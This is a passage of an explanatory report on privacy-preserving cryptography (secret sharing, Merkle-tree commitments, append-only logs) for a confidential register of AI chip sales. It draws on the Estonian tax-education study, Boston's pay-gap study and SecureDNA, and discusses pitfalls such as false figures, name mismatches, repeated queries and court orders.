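| Keyed matching | Any three of the five key servers, with a copy of the index | Every serial number in the index |
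| Encrypted gun register | The two custodians, with a copy of the directory | Which county registered each gun |
| Secret sharing | All three servers | Each distributor's sales |

Some faster methods for the comparison step fail if even two of the three servers collude. Kamara and colleagues suggest choosing custodians that are unlikely to cooperate with each other, such as the National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union. For a chip register, suitable custodians might be a chipmakers' association and a government agency, or agencies from two rival countries.

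### Showing that a record has not changed

A seller could still rewrite its records before answering a query, but a commitment makes the change visible. The seller hashes a record together with a random number and publishes the hash. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the record from the hash. If the seller later has to produce the record and the random number, anyone can hash them again and check whether the result matches the published hash.

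One published hash can cover many records. Suppose Pecan hashes each of the records for the 512 chips it sold to Johor Compute. It then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves 256 hashes, and continues until one remains, which it publishes. To prove what it recorded about one chip, Pecan shows that chip's record and nine other hashes, one for each round of pairing. The other 511 records stay secret. With a million chips, it would need to show about 20 hashes.

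This structure is a Merkle tree. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed using one for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. North Korea could hand over a single hash that committed it to a complete list of its sites, then reveal the sites one at a time as the talks progressed. The tree would have a place for each of 151,200 points on a map, including the empty ones, so North Korea could also prove whether it had declared a particular location. A chip seller could use a similar method to prove that it had never recorded selling a particular chip.

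Philippe and colleagues also describe signing a new commitment each period, with the hash of the previous one included. Each commitment depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. BIS could use this to strengthen its monthly reports, which apparently don't include serial numbers. If Pecan added a hash of its serial-number list to each report, it could no longer change the numbers unnoticed, and BIS still would not learn them.

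An agency could protect its query log the same way, by giving an auditor a hash of the log every day. If an official deleted an embarrassing search, the auditor would find out the next time they compared the log with the hash. A log built like this is called append-only, because people can add entries but can't secretly remove them.

Like a blockchain, a commitment can't show that a record was true to begin with, so Philippe and colleagues combine their scheme with inspections.

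### Systems already in use

In 2015, Estonian researchers used secret sharing to find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. The tax authority had the income data and the education ministry had the student records, but tax secrecy law was an obstacle to combining them. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the two bodies split 10,495,760 tax records and 623,361 education records among three hosts: a state IT authority, the finance ministry's IT centre and Cybernetica, the company that developed the software. The hosts signed a contract not to collude.

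Preparing the data took 384 hours and 35 minutes of computing, or about 16 days. A test with a larger set of made-up records had taken only 60 hours in a laboratory, where the servers had a faster connection to each other. The researchers also had to restart the servers about 25 times, and a restart could take a whole working day because three organisations were involved.

Getting permission took months. The finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so it relied on other researchers having reviewed it. Estonia's data protection authority decided that the study did not count as processing personal data and needed no permit.

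The results were more accurate than those of a parallel study that used ordinary anonymisation, which left out 10% to 30% of the students because too few others shared their characteristics. Applying the same anonymisation to the tax data would have removed 84% to 97%. According to Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely*, researchers later used the system for a second national education study.

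Boston's pay-gap study is closer to adding up chip sales, because it combines confidential figures from competing companies. Employers enter their payroll data, and the software splits it into pieces and masks them with random numbers, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). The Boston Women’s Workforce Council, which runs the study, sees only combined results, according to its *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*.

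The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* shows that the study grew from 69 companies in the 2016 report to 134 companies with 156,000 employees in the 2021 report. The most recent study measured a gap between men's and women's average pay of 12 cents on the dollar in 2025, down from 21 cents in 2023, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

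Massachusetts adopted the technology statewide in May 2025. Companies above a certain size must now submit payroll data every year, according to Boston University's *From Data to Policy*. This requirement is a useful precedent for chips because chip sellers probably wouldn't be volunteers, as the companies in the original Boston study were.

Baum and colleagues estimate that their SecureDNA prototype could check 10 billion base pairs (the units of DNA length) a year for about $8,000. They tested it on 67 million base pairs from real orders in the United States, Europe and China, and more than 99% of the sequences passed.

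Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, later found a flaw in how SecureDNA's computers identify each other. The key servers and the database never established who was contacting them. An attacker who tricked an honest DNA maker into connecting to a corrupted server could impersonate the DNA maker and get around the limit on queries. The researchers built a working version of the attack without breaking the cryptography. The SecureDNA team said that it also monitors for suspicious behaviour. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the flaw.

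### Research on AI chips

Little or no published work seems to apply set intersection or secret sharing to chip sales. Recent research on privacy and AI chips is mostly about what the chips compute, not who bought them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes adding a secure processor to each chip so that the chip could prove it was following a rule without revealing its owner's work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such a processor could report how much computing the chip had done, or prove that the chip had not performed certain operations. The hardware would need to withstand tampering by a government that possessed the chip, and existing products fall well short of that.

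The paper also reports Shavit's view that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for checking large training runs. He suggested running the checks on computers that both sides trust instead. This inefficiency shouldn't be a problem for sales records, because a proof about one sale takes far less computation than a proof about months of training.

### False figures, aliases, repeated questions and court orders

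Encryption can make bad data harder to notice. If Pecan reports 100 chips instead of 400, the total falls to 830 and the servers correctly calculate that Kijang is under the limit. In the Estonian project, an analyst mistakenly assigned the wrong codes to students' study status, and nobody noticed until late in the project because the resulting graphs looked plausible. The hosts shut down the system before the researchers could redo all the graphs, and some were unusable. An encrypted chip register would therefore still need inspections and buyers' confirmations.

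Names are another weak point because these methods find only exact matches. "Kijang Data Ltd" and "Kijang Data Limited" have completely different hashes, and a subsidiary with an unrelated name won't match its parent. Sellers would have to agree on an identifier, such as the company registration number of the buyer's ultimate parent, and look it up before encrypting anything.

Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a confidential figure when combined. If the regulator could choose a new limit each time, it could find Kijang's exact total among 10,000 possibilities with 14 yes-or-no questions. Fixing the limit at 1,000 doesn't fully solve this, because a seller could change its own figure instead. If Pecan reported 270 and got a "no", then reported 271 and got a "yes", it would know that its rivals had sold exactly 730 chips. Sellers should therefore commit to their figures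 beforehand, and the servers should answer only one question about each buyer in a given period.

Finally, a court could order the custodians to hand over their keys. If they were all in the United States, a single judge might be able to compel them all. Using custodians in different countries would make this harder, though governments can cooperate. Deleting the data is a stronger protection where possible. In Estonia, the hosts deleted their shares on 1 July 2015, so they had nothing left to hand over.

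American chip sellers can't delete their originals so quickly, because BIS requires them to keep records for five years. For them, encryption would protect the records from rivals, hackers and foreign governments much better than from the US government.
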